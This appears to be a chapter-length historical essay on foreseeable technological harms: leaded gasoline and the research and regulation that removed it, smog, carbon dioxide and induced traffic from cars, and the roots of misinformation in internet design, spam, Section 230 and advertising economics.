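| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded gasoline | 36 |
| Garage and filling station workers handling leaded gasoline | 57 |
| Garage and filling station workers handling unleaded gasoline | 21 |
| Workers in two plants with heavy exposure to lead dust | 61 |

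The doctors found some changes in red blood cells but no obvious clinical lead poisoning from the fuel. In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded gasoline, provided that proper regulations controlled its sale and use. The service published the work that June as *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). The service could only propose safety rules, and *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation* left each state to decide whether to adopt them.

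The study could rule out a high rate of obvious illness in adult men after about two years of exposure, but it included no children and could not detect slow damage. The committee members knew this and warned that wider use might create very different conditions, and that even the slight storage of lead they had seen might eventually cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". They urged Congress to fund further research under the surgeon general.

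They also relied on Ethyl's laboratory, which reported that about 70 percent of the lead stayed in the engine. This was surprising, because the fuel contained an ingredient meant to carry lead out of the engine. From this figure, committee member Reid Hunt very tentatively estimated that people would breathe air with about 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. By the early 1970s, levels above 2 micrograms, more than a hundred times his estimate, were common in American cities. Traffic had grown more than tenfold since 1923, but that probably explains only part of the difference.

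The government never carried out the long-term research the committee had asked for. Kehoe wrote in 1928 that it seemed unnecessary to repeat such extensive studies at public expense and that the industry should pay for them. He did the work himself and found no evidence of a public hazard.

### Kehoe, Patterson and Needleman

For the next four decades Kehoe dominated research on lead and health. He was a professor at the University of Cincinnati, director of a laboratory named after Kettering, and medical director of Ethyl. He argued that people had always carried lead in their bodies, that the body could get rid of it, and that it did no harm below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood in adults and 60 in children. American doctors now act when a child's level reaches 3.5 micrograms per decilitre.

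Kehoe was right that almost everyone had lead in their blood, but he mistook the usual amount for the natural amount. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered the mistake while trying to calculate the age of the Earth from lead in meteorites. So much lead got into the samples from the air, the water and the researchers' own bodies that Patterson had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory. In 1965 he published an estimate that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead.

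Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Both men testified to a Senate committee in 1966. Patterson lost research funding, but later work on polar ice and deep-sea sediment confirmed that most of the lead was recent and came from industry.

Patterson had shown how far lead contamination had spread, but not how ordinary levels affected people. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist who studied children, collected baby teeth, which record past exposure that a single blood test can miss. He found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse at school, even after he accounted for social background. Critics with ties to the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating data. Official reviews cleared him, and researchers in other countries obtained similar results.

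This harm was harder to foresee than lead poisoning. In the 1920s nobody could measure such small amounts of lead accurately, and critics worried mainly about recognisable illness. Later, nearly every American child had too much lead to serve as an unexposed comparison, the same problem that had ruined Kehoe's guinea pig experiment. Clark and Henderson foresaw the exposure and much of the danger, but did not predict that children without symptoms would lose some intelligence.

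### How governments removed it

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the authority that Cumming had lacked. Bridbord and Hanson, two young EPA officials who drafted the first federal health rule on leaded gasoline, describe the process in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009). Hanson had just left graduate school, and a lobbyist for an additive maker offered him a much better-paid job.

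Some government officials also opposed the rule. Health officials saw old paint as the main cause of severe lead poisoning in children and worried that a campaign against lead in gasoline would draw money away from dealing with paint. Others thought the rule would worsen the fuel shortage of 1973. Industry witnesses predicted that it would endanger as many as 50 refineries, but Bridbord and Hanson know of only one closure that was blamed on the rule, that of a small, old refinery.

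The EPA declined to rely on a National Academy of Sciences review of airborne lead because several contributors had links to the oil and additive industries. It also avoided depending on Patterson's work, which the industry was attacking, and drew on many separate studies of lead in dust and soil. It issued the rule in December 1973, after an environmental group obtained a court order forcing a decision. Ethyl sued, and three judges set the rule aside in January 1975. The full appeals court restored it in March 1976. It held that the agency could act to prevent harm without first proving that harm had occurred, largely rejecting Howard's position on the burden of proof half a century after the conference.

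The rule reduced lead in the fuel that older cars still burned. A separate requirement covered new cars, whose catalytic converters needed unleaded fuel. The average gallon contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973, and a stricter EPA limit cut that to 0.1 grams in 1986. Congress's ban on leaded gasoline for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996. Over roughly the same two decades, the average blood lead level of young American children fell from 16.5 to 3.6 micrograms per decilitre. Less lead in paint and food helped too, but blood lead levels closely followed the use of leaded gasoline.

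*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reviewed repeated blood surveys from around the world and found that blood lead fell after countries removed lead from gasoline. In a few places, including several Chinese cities, it fell when gasoline already contained little lead, so other sources mattered there. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded gasoline for cars. Some racing cars and small aircraft still use it.

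By then, engines had released more than nine million tons of lead. Old gasoline lead stirred up from the soil still accounts for about 30 to 40 percent of the lead in London's air, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025).

### The estimate of 824 million IQ points

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that lead had cost Americans alive in 2015 a total of 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 each. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points. The calculation had four steps:

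1. They took blood tests of 11,616 children aged 1 to 5 from national surveys between 1976 and 2016 and sorted the results into seven bands.
2. No such surveys exist for earlier years. So they measured how the share of children in each band changed with leaded gasoline use from 1976 to 1993, and used that relationship to estimate the shares for 1940 to 1975.
3. They assigned each band an IQ loss, based on earlier studies that followed children in several countries.
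4. They multiplied each loss by the number of people in the band who were still alive in 2015 and added up the results.

About 4.7 million people had childhood blood lead levels of at least 30 micrograms per deciliter, and they lost an average of 7.4 IQ points each. Together they lost about 35 million points, only about 4 percent of the total. Most of the loss came from smaller deficits in a very large number of people. A three-point loss in one child was too small for a doctor to notice or for a parent to trace to passing traffic.

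The total is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The second step is the most uncertain, because the most heavily exposed generation was mostly born before anyone took the measurements. McFarland and colleagues assume that gasoline and blood lead rose together in the same way as they later fell, and evidence from other countries gives this some support. The total also includes lead from paint and pipes, although gasoline was the main source for most of the period. But it leaves out everyone who had died by 2015, everyone born before 1940, and all harm to health other than lost IQ.

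Most of these children had no say in which fuel passing drivers bought. Exposure was also unequal. In the late 1970s, blood lead levels averaged 20.8 micrograms per decilitre in Black children aged 3 to 5 and 14.9 in white children of the same age.

### Whether alcohol could have replaced lead

The companies' decision would be easier to defend if lead had been their only way to stop engine knock. Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available, and many historians accepted this. Kovarik has disputed it since at least 1994, when he argued in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* that General Motors chose lead over other workable options.

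Kovarik's evidence that the companies knew of alternatives is strong. Ordinary alcohol, mixed into gasoline at 10 to 20 percent, prevents knock about as well as lead does. A US Commerce Department report from the week before the conference noted that some two dozen countries used alcohol in motor fuel. Midgley had called alcohol "the fuel of the future" in an internal memo. Four months after the conference, Howard wrote to Kettering that blends with benzol, a coal product, prevented knock at least as well as leaded gasoline. Kettering mentioned alcohols at the conference but said they could not solve the problem for most ordinary gasoline.

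That objection had some merit. Americans were using about 12 billion gallons of gasoline a year. Treating all of it took roughly 10 million gallons of tetraethyl lead, while a 10 percent alcohol blend would have taken 1.2 billion gallons of alcohol. Ford told a member of the surgeon general's committee that alcohol reportedly cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. At that price, each gallon of blended fuel would have contained 1 to 2 cents' worth of alcohol, compared with 1 cent's worth of lead, and the alcohol would have replaced some gasoline. So cost may not have been the main obstacle, but nobody had shown that distillers could produce that much alcohol at that price. Benzol had a different serious drawback, since its main ingredient, benzene, causes cancer.

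Kovarik therefore disproves the claim that no alternative existed, though he doesn't quite prove that alcohol alone could have supplied the country in 1925. Alcohol didn't have to do so alone, because refiners could have combined it with better refining methods, some of which were already coming into use, and carmakers could have kept compression lower in the meantime. The conference never compared these options. According to the *New York World*, the organisers had planned to hear from inventors of rival additives but decided at the last minute that the subject was outside the conference's scope.

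In 1996 the World Bank estimated that the health savings from giving up leaded gasoline were more than ten times the cost of switching. That ratio reflects the refineries and medical knowledge of the 1990s, so it can't be applied directly to 1925. But it suggests that a substitute could have cost considerably more than lead and still been better for the public. The companies had little reason to make that comparison, since they would have had to pay for the substitute themselves, while the health damage from lead fell on other people.

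## Smog, carbon dioxide and congestion from cars

Chemists knew that lead was poisonous before anyone put it in gasoline. Smog, global warming and traffic jams were harder to foresee, because one car causes very little of any of them. To predict them in 1900, someone would have had to guess both what came out of the exhaust and how many people would drive.

### The horse and the clean alternative

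In 1900 horses fouled American cities, each producing about 22 pounds of manure a day. The historian Joel Tarr reports in American Heritage's *Urban Pollution* that Milwaukee, a city of 350,000 people, had 12,500 horses that left 133 tons of it daily. Farmers had once paid for manure as fertiliser. By the end of the nineteenth century there was so much that stable owners had to pay to have it carted away, according to *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (Morris, 2007). Flies bred in the heaps and spread typhoid and infant diarrhoea. Horses and horse-drawn vehicles also killed 200 people in New York in 1900, a higher death rate per resident than cars caused there in 2003.

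Health reformers welcomed the car. *Scientific American* called motor vehicles "always noiseless or nearly so" and predicted enormous benefits to public health from replacing horses with them. In 1908 the writer Harold Bolce blamed horses for 20,000 deaths a year in New York, mostly from diseases carried in manure dust, and argued that the city could no longer afford to keep them.

The reformers were right about the manure, and streets became cleaner and had fewer flies. Morris thinks a modern car very likely does less environmental damage per mile than a horse did. But the reformers were comparing one car with one horse. Americans bought 4,192 cars in 1900 and 356,000 in 1912, and people with cars travelled much further than people with horses had.

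A popular story about the horse problem, told to show that forecasting is futile, is poorly sourced. In the story, *The Times* of London predicted in 1894 that nine feet of manure would bury every street in the city within about 50 years, and in 1898 a planning conference in New York broke up early because nobody could think of a solution. Morris repeats both claims. The Attic of Gallimaufry's *Crisis of 1894* (2020), a page on a personal website, traces the story to a 2004 article by the historian Stephen Davies, who cited no source, and reports no earlier version. *The Times* rejected the attribution in 2018, and 99% Invisible's *The Big Crapple* carries a correction for repeating the story. The conference apparently took place, but nobody has produced minutes showing that the delegates despaired over manure.

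The historical record suggests that people in the 1890s had some foresight about transport. In 1892 the US commissioner of labour, Carroll Wright, was already recommending electric streetcars as a healthier replacement for horses. But people did not foresee the side effects of adopting such a replacement on a huge scale.

### The search for the cause of Los Angeles smog

On 26 July 1943 a cloud of acrid smoke settled over downtown Los Angeles. It cut visibility to three blocks and stung people's eyes and throats. *City Hunting for Source of 'Gas Attack'* (Los Angeles Times, 1943) reported the next day that thousands of residents had suffered. Officials blamed a plant that made butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Public pressure closed the plant for a while, but the attacks continued.

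A streetcar strike that month had put more cars on the road before the smog formed, according to EBSCO's *Black Wednesday Demonstrates Dangers of Smog*. This was an ambiguous clue, because the strike ended on 23 July and the smog was at its worst three days later.

Car exhaust is mostly invisible, so officials targeted visible smoke. In 1947 Los Angeles County set up the country's first air pollution control district, despite opposition from oil companies and the Chamber of Commerce. The district restricted factory smoke, sulphur dioxide from refineries and burning at rubbish dumps. These measures reduced the dust falling on the area by two-thirds, to its 1940 level, according to *The Southland's War on Smog* (1997), a history by South Coast AQMD, the agency that succeeded the district. People's eyes still stung, and residents defended their 300,000 backyard incinerators by arguing that refineries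 were the real source of the problem.

Another clue came from a football game at Berkeley in 1949. Thousands of fans drove in, sat in traffic and later suffered severe eye irritation in the stadium. A state legislative committee found no industrial source nearby and concluded that exhaust must be involved, but it could not explain how.

Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, found the explanation. He had been studying the flavour of pineapples by distilling tons of fruit to obtain a few grams of the substances responsible. In 1948 he applied the same method to smoggy air. According to Caltech's *Arie Jan Haagen-Smit* (1969), he drew in several hundred cubic feet, about as much as a person breathes in a day, and condensed a few ounces of liquid from it. The liquid was mostly water but also contained aldehydes, acids and organic peroxides. Chemists knew that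 incomplete burning produced these compounds and that they irritated eyes, but nobody had reported them as significant air pollutants.

He then exposed plants to ozone, a reactive form of oxygen, in sealed chambers. The plants developed the same damage as crops near the refineries. Other researchers at the institute found that heavy smog cracked rubber in seven minutes. In the district's car park, researchers shone sunlight on car exhaust in a transparent chamber. Volunteers exposed their eyes to the resulting mixture while colleagues timed their tears with stopwatches.

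Neither cars nor refineries emitted much ozone, so it had to come from somewhere else. In 1952 Haagen-Smit announced that it formed in the air itself. In outline, and with some later chemistry added, the process works like this:

1. The heat inside an engine combines nitrogen and oxygen from the air into nitrogen oxides. Some gasoline also escapes unburned, as hydrocarbons.
2. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide and a single oxygen atom.
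3. The atom joins an ordinary oxygen molecule to form ozone.
4. Nitric oxide would normally destroy the ozone again. But hydrocarbons breaking down in sunlight convert the nitric oxide back into nitrogen dioxide before it can do so, and ozone builds up.
5. In Los Angeles, a layer of warm air often sits above cooler air near the ground and acts as a lid, while the mountains keep the pollution from blowing away.

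Caltech's *Fifty Years of Clearing the Skies* quotes Haagen-Smit as saying that either type of emission by itself "would be hardly noticed". A conscientious carmaker who had tested exhaust on animals in the 1920s would have found carbon monoxide but probably not smog. People can know every ingredient and still not know how the mixture will react in sunlight, so chemistry is less of a guide to side effects than it first appears. Los Angeles smog before about 1950 is a fair example of a harm that nobody could have known about, and Collingridge was largely right about it.

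### How the carmakers responded

That excuse did not last long. *The Air Pollution Problem In Los Angeles* (Haagen-Smit, 1950), published two years before his announcement, already listed cars alongside refineries as sources of the pollution. Business leaders replied that the ozone came down from the stratosphere and blew in from the ocean. Researchers paid by the oil companies tested this in 1954 and found little ozone on Catalina Island, off the coast. The industry's consultants also hired a chemist, Harold Johnston, to disprove Haagen-Smit's theory. Johnston later recalled that he "rapidly concluded that Haagen-Smit was a genius", according to Inside Climate News' *For Oil Industry, Clean Air Fight Was Dress Rehearsal for Climate Denial*. The industry shelved his work and let his contract lapse.

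In February 1953 Kenneth Hahn, one of the five supervisors who governed Los Angeles County, wrote to Henry Ford II to ask whether his company was doing any research on reducing exhaust fumes (Hahn, 1953). A member of Ford's news department answered that the company's engineers believed the vapours "dissipated in the atmosphere quickly and do not present an air-pollution problem". For that reason, he said, Ford had done no experiments aimed at eliminating them. This is an unusually clear case of a manufacturer that could have found out about a harm but did not investigate.

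The industry's position then shifted several times. In 1954 carmakers accepted that cars were the largest source of hydrocarbons in Los Angeles but wanted more proof that hydrocarbons caused the harm. By 1960 their trade association was telling Congress that the city's geography was to blame and that such smog was unlikely to be as frequent or severe elsewhere. Geography did play a part, but New York, Philadelphia and other cities were already reporting similar smog, according to The Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy*, a popular account of the dispute.

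Even research that the car industry had influence over identified cars as a cause of smog. The Southern California Air Pollution Foundation had elected Charles Kettering, who championed leaded gasoline at General Motors, to its board after the carmakers' association nominated him. Yet the foundation's *Final Report* (1961) identified motor vehicle exhaust as the only remaining cause of Los Angeles smog. Hahn (1965) told President Johnson that he had been writing to the heads of the car companies since 1953.

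### The antitrust case of 1969

By then the dispute was mainly about how fast carmakers could install controls. The simplest control dealt with gases that leak past the pistons into the crankcase, the compartment below the cylinders. These gases made up roughly a quarter of a car's pollution, and older cars vented them into the air. A tube could send them back into the engine to burn. A former federal emissions official recalled seeing an engineer at the carmaker Studebaker demonstrate such a tube in about 1936. General Motors fitted the device to its 1961 models for California, and all American carmakers fitted it nationwide starting with the 1963 models. It cost the buyer $5 to $10, according to TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*.

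In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring since 1953 to slow the development of pollution controls. Under a 1955 agreement they shared patents and technical data, and no company could announce or release a new device unless the others agreed. The companies denied wrongdoing and said they had pooled their research to solve a public health problem, which the government had encouraged them to do.

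Pooling research can speed it up, so the agreement alone does not prove a conspiracy. The companies' behaviour in 1964 is stronger evidence of one. California law required exhaust controls once the state had certified two workable devices, and the carmakers had been saying they could not be ready for the 1966 models. In June the state approved four devices from outside manufacturers. In August the carmakers announced they would meet the deadline. They did so with their own engine adjustments, an approach Chrysler had known about since 1957.

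The case never went to trial. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment, and in October 1969 a judge approved a settlement. The companies had refused any settlement that included an admission of liability, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970). The settlement barred them from exchanging confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. In 1971 a congressman published a 1968 Justice Department memo recommending criminal charges.

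States and cities then sued to make the companies pay to fit pollution controls to older cars. Judge Manuel Real (1973), in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, dismissed 34 of these cases. He was willing to assume that the companies had agreed to delay controls, but held that antitrust law protects competition and could not be used to remedy air pollution. A claim that smog was a public nuisance might have fitted the facts better. No court decided whether the companies had conspired.

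This makes smog after the mid-1950s hard to place on the scale of foresight. The cause was public knowledge by then, so the companies were mostly overruling outsiders' warnings. If they concealed anything, it was how cheaply and how soon they could reduce the pollution. The evidence that they concealed this is fairly strong, although nobody proved it in court.

### The 90 percent cut and the catalytic converter

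With the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress stopped basing emission limits on what the industry said was possible. The act required 1975 models to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models. It also required a 90 percent cut in nitrogen oxides between the 1971 and 1976 models. No car then on sale could meet these limits, and Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the bill could halt car production after 1 January 1975.

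Carmakers met the first deadlines mainly with the catalytic converter. Exhaust flows through a container coated with platinum and similar metals, which help hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. Later versions also break nitrogen oxides down into nitrogen and oxygen.

Officials who dealt with the carmakers recalled being told that catalytic converters were impossible, although the engineer Eugene Houdry had received a patent for one in 1956. The carmakers did have a real technical objection as long as nearly all gasoline contained lead, because lead coats the metals in a converter and ruins them. General Motors had itself helped to introduce leaded gasoline in the 1920s. The reliance on leaded gasoline is a good example of what Collingridge meant by entrenchment.

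Carmakers did not meet the full 90 percent cuts on time. The EPA granted a delay in 1973, and Congress later postponed the limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide until the 1980 and 1981 models and weakened the limit on nitrogen oxides. Even so, most new American cars had catalytic converters in 1975, five years after the act. The EPA estimates that new cars now emit about 99 percent less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did.

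Los Angeles recorded its highest ozone level, 0.68 parts per million, in 1955. The highest reading in 1996 was a little over a third of that. Much of the decline came from catalytic converters, but much also came from rules on refineries and filling stations. A 1953 rule on gasoline storage tanks alone kept 460 tons of smog-forming vapour a day out of the air. Cars took longer to clean up. Haagen-Smit identified the cause of the smog nine years after the first "gas attack", and converters became standard 23 years after that.

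### Carbon dioxide

Even a perfect catalytic converter would not reduce global warming, because carbon dioxide is one of the gases it is designed to produce. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 20 pounds of carbon dioxide.

The basic science of warming by carbon dioxide is older than the mass-produced car. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 to 6°C, somewhat more than most estimates today. He worked out how much heat the gas would trap at different latitudes, then added the warming from water vapour, which also traps heat and increases as the air warms. He knew that burning coal added carbon dioxide, but at the rate of the 1890s a large rise would have taken thousands of years, and he thought a warmer climate would be pleasant.

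In 1938 Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, estimated that burning fuel had added about 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in half a century and that three-quarters of it had stayed there. He calculated that this should have been warming the world by 0.003°C a year, and he found a rise of 0.005°C a year in records from 200 weather stations. Professional meteorologists doubted both his data and his explanation, and many scientists believed that the oceans would absorb most of the gas. Callendar expected the warming to help farming and hold off the next ice age.

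By the 1960s carmakers employed people who knew the subject well. Gilbert Plass, a physicist who had used early computers to revive the carbon dioxide theory of climate change, worked for a Ford subsidiary from the late 1950s. Ruth Reck, a physicist at General Motors, began studying the climate in the 1960s and published in *Science* in 1975. In 2020 the journalist Maxine Joselow reported in E&E News that Reck had told senior General Motors executives about her findings. Both companies later joined the Global Climate Coalition, a lobbying group that disputed the evidence for human-caused warming, and left around 2000.

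Plass and Reck published their work openly, and President Johnson's science advisers warned about carbon dioxide in 1965, so the carmakers did not keep global warming secret. A fairer charge is that they helped to spread doubts about a risk that their own scientists had taken seriously. On the scale of foresight, carbon dioxide began as an effect that scientists had predicted, though they badly underestimated its size and speed. From the mid-1960s it was a case of warnings overruled, and the companies' public statements in the 1990s came close to concealment.

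The US Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases from motor vehicles endanger public health or welfare, and it then set limits on them starting with the 2012 model year. On 12 February 2026 the agency revoked both the finding and the greenhouse gas limits, effective 20 April. Limits on ordinary pollutants remain in place (Jones 2026, *EPA Endangerment Rescission Rewrites Vehicle Rules*). Opponents have challenged the repeal in court, but as of 3 November the courts had not ruled (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*). The EPA estimates that the repeal will save Americans money, but Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates a net cost of more than $700 billion over the next 25 years.

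### Why new roads fill up

Early enthusiasts also expected the car to cure congestion, because a motor vehicle takes up less of the street than a horse and wagon and moves faster. In 1902 *The Car*, a magazine quoted in Revs Institute's *Been There, Done That*, predicted that motor cars would improve traffic flow by "one hundred percent".

This would have been a reasonable forecast if the number of journeys had stayed the same. But when a road becomes faster, people make trips they would otherwise have skipped, travel at busier hours or move further from work, and firms send out more deliveries. Traffic grows until delays put people off again. Planners call the extra driving induced traffic.

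In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner measured how much new highways increase driving, using data on interstate highways in US metropolitan areas from 1983 to 2003. Governments tend to build roads where they expect traffic to grow, so the two economists also used old maps, including a 1947 highway plan and railway routes from 1898. These helped determine where highways went but should have had little other influence on how much people drove a century later. They found that a 10 percent increase in highways led to about 10.3 percent more driving on them.

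Suppose a city has 1,000 lane miles of interstate, counting a mile of four-lane road as four, and builds another 100:

| | Before | After, if traffic stayed the same | After, with induced traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane miles | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Miles driven per day | 15.0 million | 15.0 million | 16.5 million |
| Vehicles per lane per day | 15,000 | 13,600 | 15,000 |

Because of induced traffic, each lane ends up as crowded as before, and people drive an extra 1.5 million miles a day, which adds exhaust and crashes. A planner who ignored induced traffic would wrongly promise drivers 10 percent more room.

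The new road still has some value because people want to make those extra trips. Duranton and Turner took this into account and concluded that the benefit to drivers was well below the cost of building. They also found that better public transport did not reduce traffic, since other drivers filled the space left by those who switched. Charging people to drive at busy times avoids this problem because the charge still discourages extra trips after the road clears.

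Drivers themselves suffer most of the harm from congestion, unlike the harm from smog or lead, but each driver still ignores the delay that his or her car causes to everyone behind it. Congestion was also the most foreseeable of the three effects. The editors of *The Car* could have predicted it in 1902, because faster, cheaper transport had already created more traffic in nineteenth-century cities. When operators put horse-drawn buses on rails, fares fell and many more people rode them. Railways increased the demand for horses because goods still had to get to and from the station.

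A 1938 British government survey of London's highways reported that the new Great West Road carried four and a half times as much traffic as the old route as soon as it opened, yet traffic on the old route did not fall at all. The American economist Anthony Downs argued more generally in 1962 that rush-hour traffic on urban expressways rises to meet their capacity. Governments kept building roads to relieve congestion for decades afterwards.

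## False information on the open internet

In August 1835 the New York *Sun*, a penny newspaper that depended on advertising and street sales, ran six fabricated articles about winged people living on the moon. The articles sold very well. False news for profit is much older than the internet, but the internet made false stories cheaper to publish, let far more people publish them and made those people harder to trace.

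Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. It does harm only if people believe and act on it, so its effects are harder to measure than those of smog or lead.

### A network that does not check what it carries

The US Department of Defense paid for the research that produced the internet, which began in the 1970s as a way to join existing computer networks. A computer splits each message into packets and labels each with a destination and a return address. Machines called gateways read the destination and pass the packet on. The basic design does not require them to look at the contents or check that the return address is genuine.

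David Clark of MIT, one of the internet's chief architects, explained the reasoning in a 1988 paper. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, lists seven goals in order of importance:

1. Communication continues when networks or gateways fail.
2. The internet supports several types of service.
3. It works with many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts.
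5. It is cost effective.
6. Connecting a new computer takes little effort.
7. Someone can account for the resources used.

Clark wrote that ranking the network's design goals differently would have produced an entirely different network, and that designers of a commercial network would have put accountability near the top. The military cared more about keeping the network running in wartime than about tracking who used how much of it.

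Accountability on this list means something like metering, so its last place does not reflect a decision to protect anonymous liars. But one design choice made both metering and tracing difficult. Each gateway handled every packet separately and had no way to identify which packets belonged to the same conversation, so the network kept no record of who had been talking to whom.

In comments he added in 2013, Clark found it "somewhat odd" that the 1988 list never mentions security. He had put security first in a new list he drew up around 2008. Vint Cerf, who designed the core protocols with Robert Kahn, has attributed the gap to wanting to get the project built and tested after five years of work on it, according to South China Morning Post's *The internet was born with two major flaws*.

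A network that verified every sender's identity would still have carried false stories, since many people spread them under their own names. It would have made repeat offenders easier to identify and sue, but also dissidents easier to arrest.

### Free email and the first spam

Email also relied on senders to identify themselves truthfully. The sender's software fills in the "from" line, and under the 1982 standard the receiving computer accepted it without checking. Paul Vixie, an engineer who worked on the internet's naming system, recalls in Axios' *We built the internet to be insecure* (2018) that nobody imagined people would lie in that line or send mail the recipient did not want. He thinks that trust made sense for a network of academics and military contractors.

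The documents of the time only partly support him. In November 1975 Jon Postel, who edited the network's technical papers, pointed out in a short note called *On the Junk Mail Problem* that a computer had no way to refuse messages from a source that was malfunctioning or "simply annoying". In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketing manager at Digital Equipment Corporation, emailed an advertisement for new computers to about 400 people. Recipients complained, the network's managers reprimanded his company, and few people tried it again for years. Reprimands no longer worked by April 1994, when two Arizona lawyers advertised their immigration services in more than 5,000 online discussion groups. They ignored the outrage and wrote a book advising others to do the same.

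Spam is profitable because sending it costs almost nothing. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Chris Kanich and colleagues took over part of a network of hijacked computers and tracked about 350 million emails advertising a pharmacy. Only 28 recipients tried to buy anything, or one for every 12.5 million emails, and their orders were typically about $100. If each email had cost a hundredth of a cent to send, the spammer would have paid $1,250 for each $100 order.

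Justin Rao and David Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers worldwide took in about $200 million. Email providers eventually made the problem bearable with automatic filters, which work fairly well because spam arrives in bulk and usually tries to sell something or steal a password. False news stories are harder to filter because they lack such consistent features.

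### Section 230 and how courts read it

Under American law, a newspaper is responsible for a defamatory article it prints, but a bookshop is responsible for a defamatory book only if it knew or should have known what was in it. Early online services fitted neither category. In 1991 a federal court compared CompuServe, which did not review posts on its forums, to a bookshop. In 1995 a New York court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy removed offensive posts. A company that moderated its forums therefore took on more legal risk than one that did not.

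Congress reversed this in February 1996. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, no online service can "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else supplies. A separate clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

The law's text left open whether a service kept its protection after learning that a post was false, and Kenneth Zeran's lawsuit settled the question. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts with jokes about the dead and gave the phone number of Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Soon he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He told AOL, which took the first advertisement down, but others appeared.

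In November 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected AOL even after Zeran had complained. The judges reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would have a financial incentive to delete anything that anyone objected to. The ruling left Zeran with nobody to hold responsible, because he had not sued the author either. He said AOL's records were too poor to identify the person.

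Most courts followed this reading. In 2008 another appeals court limited it in a case about Roommates.com, holding that a company loses protection for content it helps make unlawful. Lawyers still argue about how this applies to posts that a company's software recommends.

Critics sometimes blame Section 230 for too much, since repealing it would have helped people who were defamed, like Zeran, but left most false health stories legal. A false claim that a vaccine causes infertility defames nobody, and the First Amendment protects many false statements. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2012, when it struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals.

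Its larger effect was probably to remove a reason for companies to monitor their services closely, and Congress did not give them another. Khoo's 2026 opinion essay, *The 6 Phases of the Death of the Open Internet*, points out that neither the 1996 legislation nor the 1998 laws on copyright and children's privacy imposed general duties of safety or transparency. Later attempts to change the law faced conflicting demands. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* describes Democrats seeking changes that would make platforms remove more content, and Republicans seeking changes to stop what they see as bias against conservatives. A 2021 proposal to add an exception for health misinformation stalled.

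### How advertising came to pay for the web

Ethan Zuckerman worked from 1994 to 1999 for Tripod, a company that let people publish web pages for free. In a 2014 essay for *The Atlantic*, which Quartz reprinted as *I created the original pop-up ad and I'm sorry*, he recalls trying dozens of ways to make money, including subscriptions and T-shirts, but investors backed advertising.

In the 1990s, a large car company found its banner ad on a Tripod page celebrating anal sex. In response, Zuckerman wrote code for the first pop-up ad, which opened in a separate window so that it would seem less connected with the page. Companies were already paying to advertise alongside pages that nobody had reviewed.

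One advantage of advertising was that it let websites serve people who had no way to pay online. Few people outside rich countries had credit cards, and online payment services such as PayPal did not start until 1999. In 1996 Tripod noticed that Malaysia was one of its four largest sources of users, and a professor who read the pages told Zuckerman that the country's political opposition was using them. Tripod could not sell advertising to reach these users, but it kept hosting their pages. Most of them could not have used the site if it had charged a subscription.

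However, each reader brings in very little money. Quartz cites a calculation based on Facebook's results for one quarter of 2014, when it made $791 million in profit from 1.32 billion users, or about 60 cents each. Each user spent roughly 60 hours on the site in that time, so an hour of attention earned about a penny. A business like that needs enormous audiences and very cheap material. Zuckerman argues that this business model rewards whatever gets clicks, largely regardless of whether people think about what they read.

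Inventing a story is cheaper than reporting one. Suppose a website earns $5 for every 1,000 page views. A story that takes a reporter two days and costs $500 needs 100,000 views to break even, while a made-up story that costs $10 needs 2,000. Subscriptions weaken this advantage because a reader who feels cheated can cancel.

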